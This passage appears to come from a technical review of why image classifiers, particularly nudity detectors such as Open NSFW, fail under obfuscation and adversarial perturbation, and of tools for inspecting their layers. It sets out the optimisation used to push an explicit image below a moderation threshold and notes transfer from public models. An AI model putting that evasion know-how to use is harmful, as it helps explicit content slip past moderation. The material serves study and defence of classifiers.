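People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50 scored 22.1% and the other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. These scores exclude answers that matched neither category, which made up a substantial share of all answers.

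Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of random paintings, which made local texture a poor guide to the category. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it was more robust than the original to almost every distortion they tried except blur, which they attributed to its reliance on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later research suggesting that training on stylised pictures may help for other reasons.

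Burgert and colleagues also question the experiment. The supposed textures contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have directed their attention to shape. A preference between conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network needs either one in an ordinary picture.

To measure that need, they suppressed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much of the original accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed the texture, or removed the colour:

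| Viewer or network | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The 6-by-6 shuffle shows how such a loss could arise with depth. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so a first-layer activation usually depends on only one piece. By the end of stage 1 in a 50-layer ResNet, nearly every receptive field spans more than one piece. The shuffle therefore mostly breaks combinations of features, though it also adds false edges where the pieces meet.

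By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture intact, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The shuffle's larger effect may partly reflect how much information it destroyed.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to estimate how well a collection of pictures separates into categories. If $J$ is the variation between categories divided by the variation within them, the damage is

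$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{distorted}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from a distortion that bent the picture's shapes. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks rely more strongly on texture.

However, they also changed the distortions, using ordinary blur instead of an edge-preserving filter, and bending instead of shuffling. Blur already hurt four of the five networks more than bending did at the pilot settings, before they matched the damage. The new result may therefore come as much from the choice of distortions as from the matching. Ordinary blur also weakens outlines, so it doesn't test texture alone.

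*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the mixed pictures with separate shape and texture pictures that people could recognise more consistently. People's agreement about the textures rose from 0.29 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. A standard ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old pictures to 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost no preference. Kim and colleagues chose categories with especially distinctive shapes or textures, so the balance between shape and texture could differ for others.

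They also point out that shape bias, being a ratio, doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better.

The claim that convolutional networks use texture instead of shape is therefore too strong. Blurring an image and breaking up its local arrangements can both cause large losses in accuracy, and which causes the larger loss depends on the network and the test. The evidence on colour is more consistent for ordinary objects. In the pilot test by Jiang and colleagues, greyscale reduced accuracy the least for all ten models, and the convolutional networks kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average.

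### Skin colour and texture

The experiments on texture and shape did not test explicit-image detectors, so applying their results to nudity is an inference. Because explicit photographs usually show large areas of skin, its colour and smooth texture are probably useful cues during training. A detector could learn to depend on these cues much more than an ImageNet classifier does.

Medical images show that such differences are possible. Burgert and colleagues trained the same 50-layer design on several medical image collections, including one of skin lesions. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the colour collections, while smoothing texture reduced accuracy relatively little on the skin-lesion images. But diagnosing a lesion is a different task from recognising nudity, and these networks had no prior training on ImageNet.

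The evidence from moderation is indirect. The results for tints in the 2019 test and the early trouble Malèna's classifier had with bare skin are both consistent with classifiers relying on skin cues. But in 2026, converting pornographic images to greyscale reversed few of the commercial services' decisions, which suggests that those services did not rely heavily on colour. However, they may not have been convolutional.

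Noise or a brick pattern could weaken a detector that depends on smooth skin by making its middle layers respond as if the skin were rough. Blur should largely preserve smoothness, so the drop in Open NSFW's scores under strong blur suggests that the model also needs outlines or finer details. A direct test would remove colour, texture and arrangement separately from the same explicit pictures, while keeping the content equally recognisable to people.

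### Damaged features and changed scenes

Noise, blur and low contrast mainly damage the edges and textures that later channels combine. Other obfuscations leave many of those features intact but change their surroundings. For example, *PerspectiveComposition*, from the benchmark by Stimberg and colleagues, keeps the original outlines but shrinks and slants them and surrounds them with a second coherent scene.

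Average pooling can weaken a body part's signal when the picture is shrunk. At half the original width, a part that covered four positions in the last feature maps may cover only one. In the earlier example, the channel's average would fall from 0.49 to 0.12 even if its response stayed at 6. Most of the other activations come from the surrounding scene, and the smaller part may no longer match a channel that learned it at a larger size. Cropping to each person before classification, as Malèna does, should help with this problem but not with noise inside the crop.

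Overlays belong partly to both groups. A pattern across the whole picture adds false edges in the first layer. A half-transparent photograph does too, but it also adds objects and a scene that channels in the late layers may respond to.

The benchmark results support treating these problems separately. CLIP did slightly worse than comparable trained models on *ColorPatternOverlay* and *LowContrastTriangles*, but better on *PerspectiveComposition*. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data contained similar scenes. Using CLIP for the perspective scenes and the best vision transformer for the other two raised worst-case accuracy from about 62% to 69.8%.

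Training on one obfuscation also helped unevenly with others. Accuracy on *ColorPatternOverlay* rose significantly after training on any one of several obfuscations that disturb local patterns, including halftones, shifted lines and repeated text. Training on perspective changes or on pictures pasted into photographs brought only small gains on *PerspectiveComposition*, although that obfuscation combines the two. Since Stimberg and colleagues measured only accuracy, the link to particular layers remains an inference. If it is correct, recordings from inside the network should show that early layers keep much of their response to an embedded picture and that most of its effect is lost in later layers, while noise disturbs the response from the first layer onwards.

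## Perturbations computed from the network itself

In the *UnsafeBench* robustness test, optimised perturbations fooled classifiers that random noise of the same size barely affected. This is because an optimised perturbation changes each pixel in a direction chosen based on the network's weights.

### How small changes add up

A filter's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, so changing each value by $\delta_i$ shifts the output by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Suppose no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The shift is largest when every value with a positive weight rises by $\varepsilon$ and every value with a negative weight falls by $\varepsilon$:

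$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the changes mostly cancel. The typical size of the shift (its standard deviation) is then only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Each filter in Open NSFW's first layer has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. If a filter's weights all have the same magnitude, the aligned change shifts its output $147/\sqrt{147}\approx 12$ times as far as the random one. An aligned change of 1% of the brightness range therefore shifts the output about as far as random noise of 12%.

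Equal weights give the largest ratio. The ratio is about 9.7 for normally distributed weights and 2.3 for the Sobel filter, which has only six non-zero weights.

The ratio grows with the number of inputs, and the whole picture has 150,528. A small change to the picture shifts the difference $a_1-a_0$, which determines Open NSFW's score, by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$ and the gradient $g_i$ measures how strongly the difference responds to it. If all the gradients had the same magnitude, an aligned change would be about 388 times as effective as a random one. Real gradients are uneven and change as the picture changes, so the advantage is smaller, but it can still be far greater than for a single filter.

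Neighbouring positions share most of their pixels, so no pattern can suit all 64 filters at every position. A pattern doesn't need to, because only the combined effect on $a_1-a_0$ matters.

### The optimisation problem

For a moderation classifier, the maker of the perturbation wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\bigl[a_1(x+\delta)-a_0(x+\delta)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon,\;\;0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1\;\text{ for every } i$$

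The first condition is meant to keep the change invisible, and the second keeps every pixel value within the range a picture can store. The perturbation succeeds if the score drops below the threshold. Researchers call the resulting picture an adversarial example. Some researchers limit the total squared change, or the number of pixels that change, instead of the largest change to any one value.

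There are far too many possible perturbations to test them all on a deep network, so every practical search is approximate. If one search fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness.

### Growth through the layers

A deep network can also amplify a disturbance from one layer to the next. If the disturbance's size relative to the activations grew by 10% in each of fifty layers, its relative size would end up about 117 times as large.

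Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each layer $\ell$ they compared the activations $f_\ell$ for an original picture $x$ and a changed one $x'$:

$$E_\ell=\frac{\|f_\ell(x')-f_\ell(x)\|}{\|f_\ell(x)\|}$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The relative change at the top layer, averaged over 30 pictures, was much larger for optimised perturbations than for random noise.

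Liao and colleagues first trained a denoiser, a network that cleans a picture before the classifier receives it, to restore the original pixels. On the strongest perturbations aimed at the classifier, it removed more than 60% of the pixel-level difference. But accuracy stayed at about 14%, compared with 77% on clean pictures, because the remaining disturbance grew until it was almost as large at the top layer as it would have been without the denoiser.

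They then trained a denoiser to restore the classifier's final outputs instead of the pixels, and accuracy rose to 69%. Yet the pictures it produced differed more from the originals, pixel for pixel, than the perturbed pictures did. The size of a change in the pixels is evidently a poor guide to its effect. (The perturbations in this test took no account of the denoiser, so the 69% doesn't show how well it would resist one that did.)

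Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, examined feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50. In their examples, a channel that responded mainly to the object in a clean image also responded across the background after they perturbed the image. The network classified one perturbed image of a digital clock as a space heater. Xie and colleagues describe the noise in the feature maps as easy to see but hard to measure, partly because changing a network's design or training can alter the scale of all its activations.

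An indirect test of the idea used a 152-layer ResNet with added blocks that smooth the feature maps to suppress noise. With adversarial training, the network's accuracy on perturbed pictures was only slightly higher with the blocks (55.7%) than without them (52.5%).

Changing the first layer may also help. *First line of defense* (2024) reports that networks were more robust, and their feature maps less noisy, with larger filters, more filters and an added max pooling step. The benefit from max pooling is surprising because max pooling passed on more noise than average pooling in tests by Xu and colleagues, though those tests concerned the end of the network.

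Growth alone doesn't determine whether a perturbation succeeds. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) changed a single pixel in small CIFAR-10 photographs and traced the effect through a ResNet. Of 1,000 attempts, 318 changed the network's classification. In the successful example they show, the disturbance spread from one point until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid.

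But the perturbations in some failed attempts spread just as strongly. In one, the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%, and in another only from 100% to 99%. The average change in the feature maps was also very similar for successes and failures, but this is weaker evidence than the individual cases because the formula as printed lets positive and negative changes cancel.

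Open NSFW's final layer shows how two disturbances of the same size can have different effects. Let $v_k$ be the weight that channel $k$ has in the "unsafe" sum minus its weight in the "safe" sum. If the channel's average changes by $\Delta m_k$, the decision changes by

$$\Delta(a_1-a_0)=\sum_k v_k\,\Delta m_k$$

If two channels both have $v_k=2$, and one average rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, the effects cancel and the score stays the same. If both averages fall by 1, the difference drops by 4, which lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.65. A map of where the activations changed, or by how much, would not distinguish these cases without the weights that follow.

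### Competing explanations

The arithmetic of aligned changes doesn't explain why training leaves networks so sensitive to changes that people can't see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that networks are too close to linear. Earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. In a network like Open NSFW, $a_1-a_0$ is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, as long as the same activations stay positive and the same ones are the largest in each max-pooling window. Under those conditions, thousands of tiny aligned changes add up just as they do for a single filter.

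This account led to a fast method for making perturbations and offered a reason why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the account also fits the greater resistance to perturbations of shallow radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored example.

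*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an original picture and its perturbed version lie in the same linear region of the network. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the network behaves less linearly in the direction of the perturbation than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. The result rules out exact linearity, but a network can still respond almost linearly to a perturbation that crosses many regions if the gradients change little at each border.

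Adversarial training also poses a difficulty for the linearity account. According to the 2023 paper, it can make networks more linear, although it also makes them more robust to these perturbations. This is possible because small changes to the input have little effect on the output of a linear function with small gradients. The total size of the gradients therefore probably matters more than linearity, and the account doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves that total so large.

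In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the training pictures, which contain patterns that help to predict the category but are so fragile that a tiny change can reverse them. Their main evidence came from training a network on mislabelled pictures. For example, they would perturb a photograph of a dog so that an existing network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, every such label is wrong, but a new network trained on these pictures learned to classify clean pictures correctly, so the perturbations must contain something useful for recognising real cats.

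The Fourier experiments by Yin and colleagues are consistent with this, since their networks could classify many photographs from fine detail that people could barely see. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that another mechanism could produce the same result on mislabelled pictures.

One proposed explanation for why these perturbations work is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has channels. A feature is any property of the picture that the network tracks, such as fur or a curved outline. With $n$ channels, at most $n$ features can have directions that don't overlap. If the network stores more, activating one feature slightly activates others. This causes little trouble in ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but a perturbation can activate many of them in a coordinated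 way. For example, if 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 changes the target by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis first tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both. Then they turned to an 18-layer ResNet, where nobody can count the true features. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. The average number of active entries per layer was:

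| Layer | Clean pictures | Perturbed in one step | Perturbed in many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Residual stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Residual stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Residual stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Residual stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The one-step perturbation had the larger effect in the first layer but almost none in the last stage. In the last stage, the many-step perturbation, usually the more effective kind, activated 2.8 times as many entries as a clean picture did. Gorton and Lewis think it exploits interference that has built up over the layers. However, unusual activations of any kind might take more entries to describe, and the table doesn't include random noise or blur, which could rule this out.

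They also found that the autoencoders described adversarially trained ResNets more accurately with the same number of active entries, which suggests less superposition. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by forcing information through a narrow layer. In an artificial task, the network received several pieces of evidence for each category and had to pick the category with the largest total. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were categories, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation. With fewer units, perturbations worked, and the rate at which they transferred to another network ranged from 5% when the two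 networks' feature arrangements were unrelated to 98% when they were nearly identical.

Stevinson and colleagues also report that the perturbations they found closely matched the ones their theory predicted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the network is linear. The predicted direction is therefore the gradient of the difference between two category scores, and a gradient-based search would move roughly that way whatever the cause of the vulnerability. The result without compression is more informative, though the task contains no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe.

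In networks trained on photographs, the theory worked best under severe compression. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and compared the overlaps between categories with how perturbations affected categories other than the original and intended answers. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit networks were also much less accurate on clean pictures (59%, against 89%). Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a common training penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, apparently because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

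They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that their account complements the others. However, their account conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues on one point: it attributes fragility to how the network stores a pattern, not to the pattern itself.

The theory has not been tested on Open NSFW. The model's final layer has 1,024 channels for only two categories, so it can represent them without superposition. Any important superposition would have to be among features in earlier layers, but Stevinson and colleagues' main experiments concern the final layer.

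### What uploaders use in practice

Evading a filter doesn't necessarily require perturbations computed from the network. Yuan and colleagues checked their 2018 collection for pictures that looked almost unaltered but had evaded all four detectors, and found none. To test whether Malèna might have overlooked such pictures, they made 200 optimised perturbations against Open NSFW. All 200 evaded Open NSFW, but Malèna caught 196. They inferred that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of visible distortions and did not compute gradients.

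The 196 catches show that Malèna could find perturbations made for a different network, but not that it would find ones made for Malèna itself. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew its design could evade it. Their search also included only pictures that had evaded all four detectors, so it could have missed perturbations that fooled only the detector they were computed against. Some of the collected images may have had no visible distortion. Ordinary detector errors more likely explain those, but the search doesn't rule out perturbations aimed at a single detector.

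Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar argument about machine-learning security as a whole in their 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no new observations.

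Later field evidence on images is consistent with this, since the changes in the advertisements that Patane documented were all visible. An uploader can make such changes with ordinary editing tools and see at once whether the picture is still clear. Making an optimised perturbation takes more skill, and its effect may be lost if the platform resizes or recompresses the picture.

An attacker can optimise a change without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random variations and keeps whichever works best. Attackers also don't always need access to the target network's weights. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations computed on public models could fool commercial image classifiers. That was a laboratory demonstration,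 and they acknowledge that simpler methods often achieve the same ends in practice.

The published cases still fit the claim that attackers seldom compute gradients, but they don't show that attackers can't. These cases may also be incomplete, since people notice a black box or heavy blur much more easily than a perturbation designed to be invisible. To find invisible perturbations, a platform could look for pictures that clearly break its rules and appear undistorted, yet score low on its own classifier and high on an unrelated one. Some of those would be ordinary errors, so the platform would still have to examine how its classifier processed each picture.

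## Ways to observe what a layer is doing

Calculation can predict how noise or blur should change a network's feature maps, but finding out what happened to a particular picture requires recording its activations. Open NSFW computes several million activations for every picture, so any method of inspecting them has to discard most of that information. The methods differ in what they keep and in how they tend to mislead.

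### Displaying and measuring the change

The simplest method is to pass a clean picture and its altered version through the network and print a layer's feature maps side by side as small greyscale images, as in the 2019 comparison for Open NSFW. This quickly reveals gross changes, such as false edges all over a blank wall. It works less well in late layers. Open NSFW's last stage has 1,024 maps of only 7 by 7 values, and few of them show anything recognisable.

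Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* that one picture can produce hundreds of maps, and that it takes many pictures to work out what a single channel responds to. A viewer who picks the maps that look most different may be picking channels that vary a lot in any picture. Choosing the channels in advance and printing both versions on the same brightness scale reduces this risk.

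A normalised difference replaces the viewer's impression with a number. For channel $k$, with clean activations $A_k$ and altered activations $A'_k$, it is

$$D_k=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bigl|A'_k(i,j)-A_k(i,j)\bigr|}{\sum_{i,j}\bigl|A_k(i,j)\bigr|}$$

This is the ratio that Liao and colleagues computed for whole layers, applied to one channel. Averaging it over many pictures gives a ranking of channels or a curve across layers. But the ratio doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A response that disappears completely gives $D_k=1$, while one that moves intact to a new position gives $D_k=2$, so a rotated picture can get a higher value than one whose edges have vanished. Channels that barely respond to the clean picture also get very large values, because the denominator is close to zero. Dividing by the channel's usual variation between clean pictures instead avoids these large values.

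The propagation maps of Vargas and Su keep the position of a change and merge the channels instead:

$$P_{\max}(i,j)=\max_k\bigl[A_k(i,j)-A'_k(i,j)\bigr],\qquad P_{\text{avg}}(i,j)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[A_k(i,j)-A'_k(i,j)\bigr]$$

Vargas and Su set the colour scale by the largest clean activation in the layer, so a bright spot marks a change about as large as the strongest normal response. As printed, the first formula registers only activations that fall. Suppose two channels both give 1 at the same position in the clean picture, then 6 and 0.5 in the altered one. The differences are −5 and 0.5, and the map records 0.5, missing the larger change. This would be a serious flaw in a study of noise, which mostly adds false responses. The paper's abstract mentions absolute differences, so the published maps may have used them.

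Because the maps for successful and failed attempts looked alike, Vargas and Su learned more by moving the altered pixel. The same change still fooled the ResNet in 31.3% of cases when applied to a neighbouring pixel, compared with 3.1% at a random position. They concluded that the weak points are receptive fields rather than individual pixels.

### Comparing sets of pictures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same pictures. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing networks, but it can equally compare one layer's responses to clean and altered pictures. Let each row of $X$ hold the layer's activations for one clean picture and the same row of $Y$ its activations for the altered version. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear form, as given in *Universality and individuality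 in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains it as the cosine of the angle between two tables, each listing how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of pictures. If pictures that were alike to the layer before blurring are still alike afterwards, CKA is high.

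CKA is unaffected by some changes that matter a great deal to a moderation classifier. It subtracts the means, which removes any shift that is the same for every picture, but such shifts matter in Open NSFW because it normalises with stored statistics. CKA is also unaffected by a change of scale. If an obfuscation halves every activation entering the final layer, CKA between the original and obfuscated activations is exactly 1. But for an image where $a_1-a_0$ is 2, ignoring the layer's constants, that difference falls to 1 and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would flag the original image but miss the obfuscated one.

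CKA can also be high by chance when there are too few pictures. For two unrelated sets of random activations, it is roughly $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ is the number of activations per picture and $n$ is the number of pictures. With 1,024 channel averages per picture, this gives about 0.95 for 50 pictures and 0.09 for 10,000. Corrected versions exist, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) adds that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, which is a reason to compare a layer only with itself.

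### Projecting activations back to pixels

A deconvolutional network runs the layers backwards to trace a strong activation to the part of the picture that caused it. It keeps the chosen activation and sets all others in that layer to zero. It then undoes the pooling, rectifies, and applies the filters in reverse, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The output is an image of the pattern that seems to have produced the activation.

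Compton applied this method in 2016 to an early version of a nudity classifier made by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. On explicit pictures, the projections showed the body parts that the model was supposed to find. On harmless ones, they suggested that it had also learned to treat red lips and navels as signs of explicit content. Compton attributed this to the permitted training pictures containing too few of either. The test set of 428,271 images probably had the same gap, so accuracy figures alone would not have exposed the problem. The post reports no retraining to confirm the explanation.

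Compton also made two kinds of heatmaps by sliding a window across the picture and having the network score either the window's contents alone or the picture with the window covered. The method needs no access to the network's layers, but the maps were too blurry to explain what had gone wrong in training.

Projections are sharper, but this is not evidence that they are accurate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, which found that deconvolutional networks partly reconstruct the input. A projection may therefore show a navel because the photograph contains one, whether or not the classifier uses it. Similarly, noise in a picture could appear in the projection even if it had no influence on the score. Changing the colour of the lips and measuring the score would test Compton's finding more directly.

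### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM takes a picture and one of the network's output scores, and produces a coarse heatmap of the areas that raised the score. It uses the feature maps $A_k$ of the last convolutional layer. For each channel it averages the gradient of the score $S$ over the map's $Z$ positions, then uses those averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)},\qquad G(i,j)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Bigr)$$

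The heatmap is unusually easy to interpret for Open NSFW. If $S$ is the difference $a_1-a_0$, every gradient in channel $k$ is $v_k/49$, where $v_k$ is again the channel's "unsafe" weight minus its "safe" weight. Before negative values are set to zero, the heatmap's 49 values add up to $a_1-a_0$, apart from a constant, so each value is exactly what that position contributes to the difference. Subtracting the altered picture's map from the clean one's therefore shows where the evidence was lost.

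The usual heatmap for "unsafe" discards negative values, which mark the positions that counted towards "safe". If a texture overlay adds evidence for "safe" but leaves the evidence for "unsafe" in place, the heatmap may hardly change.

The location of a bright square on the map can also mislead. When a program stretches the map over the picture, each position covers a square 32 pixels wide, but its receptive field is wider than the whole image. Something elsewhere in the image may therefore be partly responsible for a bright square over someone's shoulder.

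### Regions for human moderators

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, put Grad-CAM to practical use. Their system, uGuard, covers the harmful part of a picture so that moderators and investigators can examine the rest without seeing it. It handles sexually explicit pictures, cyberbullying and self-harm, with a separate ResNet-50 classifier for each. Because optimised perturbations could mislead both the classifier and the heatmap, the system tries to remove them before it explains anything:

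1. A filter separates the picture's low frequencies from its fine detail.
2. The system discards the original fine detail and rebuilds it from a dictionary of patterns learned from clean pictures. It chooses the dictionary whose category best matches the picture's late-layer activations.
3. A classifier trained partly on perturbed pictures judges the result.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", another program divides the picture into about 30 regions of similar colour, and the system ranks them by their average Grad-CAM value.
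5. It takes the top eight regions, blacks out every possible combination of them (256 in all), and keeps the version with the lowest penalty.

For a version that covers the set of pixels $M$ out of $N$, the penalty is

$$J(M)=p_{\text{unsafe}}(M)+\frac{|M|}{N}+\mathbf{1}[\text{still classified as unsafe}]$$

where $p_{\text{unsafe}}(M)$ is the classifier's score after covering. If even the best version remains unsafe, the system expands the covered regions by five pixels at a time until the verdict changes or it has covered half the picture.

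Bethany and colleagues compared this search with five existing methods on 151 pictures per category. Four were Grad-CAM and three related heatmap methods, each covering the 20% of pixels with the highest values. The fifth was LIME, which covers random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the effects. The table omits the three related methods, all of which changed fewer decisions than the region search in every category. Each cell gives the share of decisions that changed to "safe", followed by the average share of the picture covered:

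| Method | Sexually explicit | Cyberbullying | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 48%, 20% | 81%, 20% | 63%, 20% |
| LIME | 100%, 66% | 100%, 61% | 100%, 77% |
| Region search | 70%, 22% | 95%, 13% | 87%, 11% |
| Region search with expansion | 97%, 27% | 99.5%, 13% | 95%, 14% |

The search looks for coverings that change this classifier's classification, so some of its advantage comes from the measure itself. A changed classification also doesn't prove that the black area hid the harmful part, because black patches are themselves an obfuscation and the classifier may misclassify images that contain them.

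Human review is therefore more convincing. Bethany and colleagues ran the system on 1,020 explicit and self-harm pictures from websites and social media, and judged 933 of the results (91.5%) safe to view. That rate covers only pictures the classifier had recognised as unsafe. The researchers call the pictures adversarial but don't describe checking whether anyone had perturbed them.

In laboratory tests, the reconstruction step and the hardened classifier together were 90.1% accurate on the explicit category without perturbation and 84.1% to 88.7% accurate under four kinds of optimised perturbation, two of which were absent from training. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 0% and 63.6%. Bethany and colleagues left attacks on the reconstruction step to future work. The step replaces only fine detail, so it would probably do little against a tint, a large sticker or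 a faded picture, which also change the low frequencies.

They also surveyed 100 social media users, half of whom rated fully blurred pictures and half partly blurred ones. On a seven-point scale for whether the picture gave enough information, partial blurring averaged 4.7 and full blurring 2.3. They did not measure whether moderators worked faster or suffered less harm. The approach suits only pictures in which a particular area is the problem, which excludes hateful memes that depend on combining an image with text.

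### Tracing where the paths separate

A heatmap of the last layer doesn't show where in the network a failure began. AEVis, a tool that Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) present in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for that point by comparing three pictures: a clean one, its perturbed version, and a clean picture from the category that the network wrongly chose. For each picture, the tool searches for a datapath, the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the prediction:

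$$F_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{F_s\subseteq F}\;\bigl(p(x)-p(x;F_s)\bigr)^2+\lambda|F_s|$$

$F$ is the set of all feature maps, $p(x)$ is the network's normal prediction, and $p(x;F_s)$ is its prediction when only the maps in $F_s$ contribute. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping more maps. Testing every subset is impossible, so the tool gives each map a weight between 0 and 1 and optimises the weights. It then draws the three datapaths as curves, which run closer together in layers where the datapaths use similar maps.

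In the main example, a 101-layer ResNet classified a perturbed picture of a panda as a monkey. An expert who used the tool found that the datapaths for the clean and perturbed pictures began to separate in an early layer, at a feature map that detected boundaries between black and white. This map responded to the outline of the ear only in the clean picture, and a later map then failed to detect the ear in the perturbed one. The perturbation also produced a response to an eye, which later maps combined with nearby stripes into a monkey's face. In another example, the network mistook a cannon for a racket after failing to detect the wheel.

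These accounts are plausible, and a blur might work similarly, removing an edge and then the body part that depends on it. But the same expert chose both pictures and supplied much of the reasoning, some of which the paper calls speculation. Different sets of maps can also preserve a prediction equally well. In a small test network, Cao and colleagues found two equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer, using different maps that both detected the head. They therefore added a term that favours maps shared between pictures. This makes the curves easier to compare, but some of their similarity then comes from the method.

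There is no known correct datapath to test against, so Cao and colleagues counted how often a perturbed picture's path moved steadily away from the original category and towards the wrong one over the last eight layers. When they used the most similar picture from the wrong category for comparison, this happened for 4.2% of perturbed pictures on average across 100 categories, compared with 1.1% for an earlier method. The criterion was strict, but the result suggests that the steady shift in the panda example is uncommon. It may be even harder to find in a nudity detector, where "safe" covers pictures as different as landscapes and tax forms, and there is no typical picture to compare with.

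Li and colleagues criticise datapath methods because they are complicated and their results can vary with randomness in the computation. Their system examines only the last convolutional layer. It alters the pictures and the channels, ranks the channels by several measures of vulnerability, and groups those with similar roles. To show what a channel responds to, it enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the picture and blacks out everything below a threshold. A user can then check whether a channel that marked wheels in a clean picture still marks them after perturbation.

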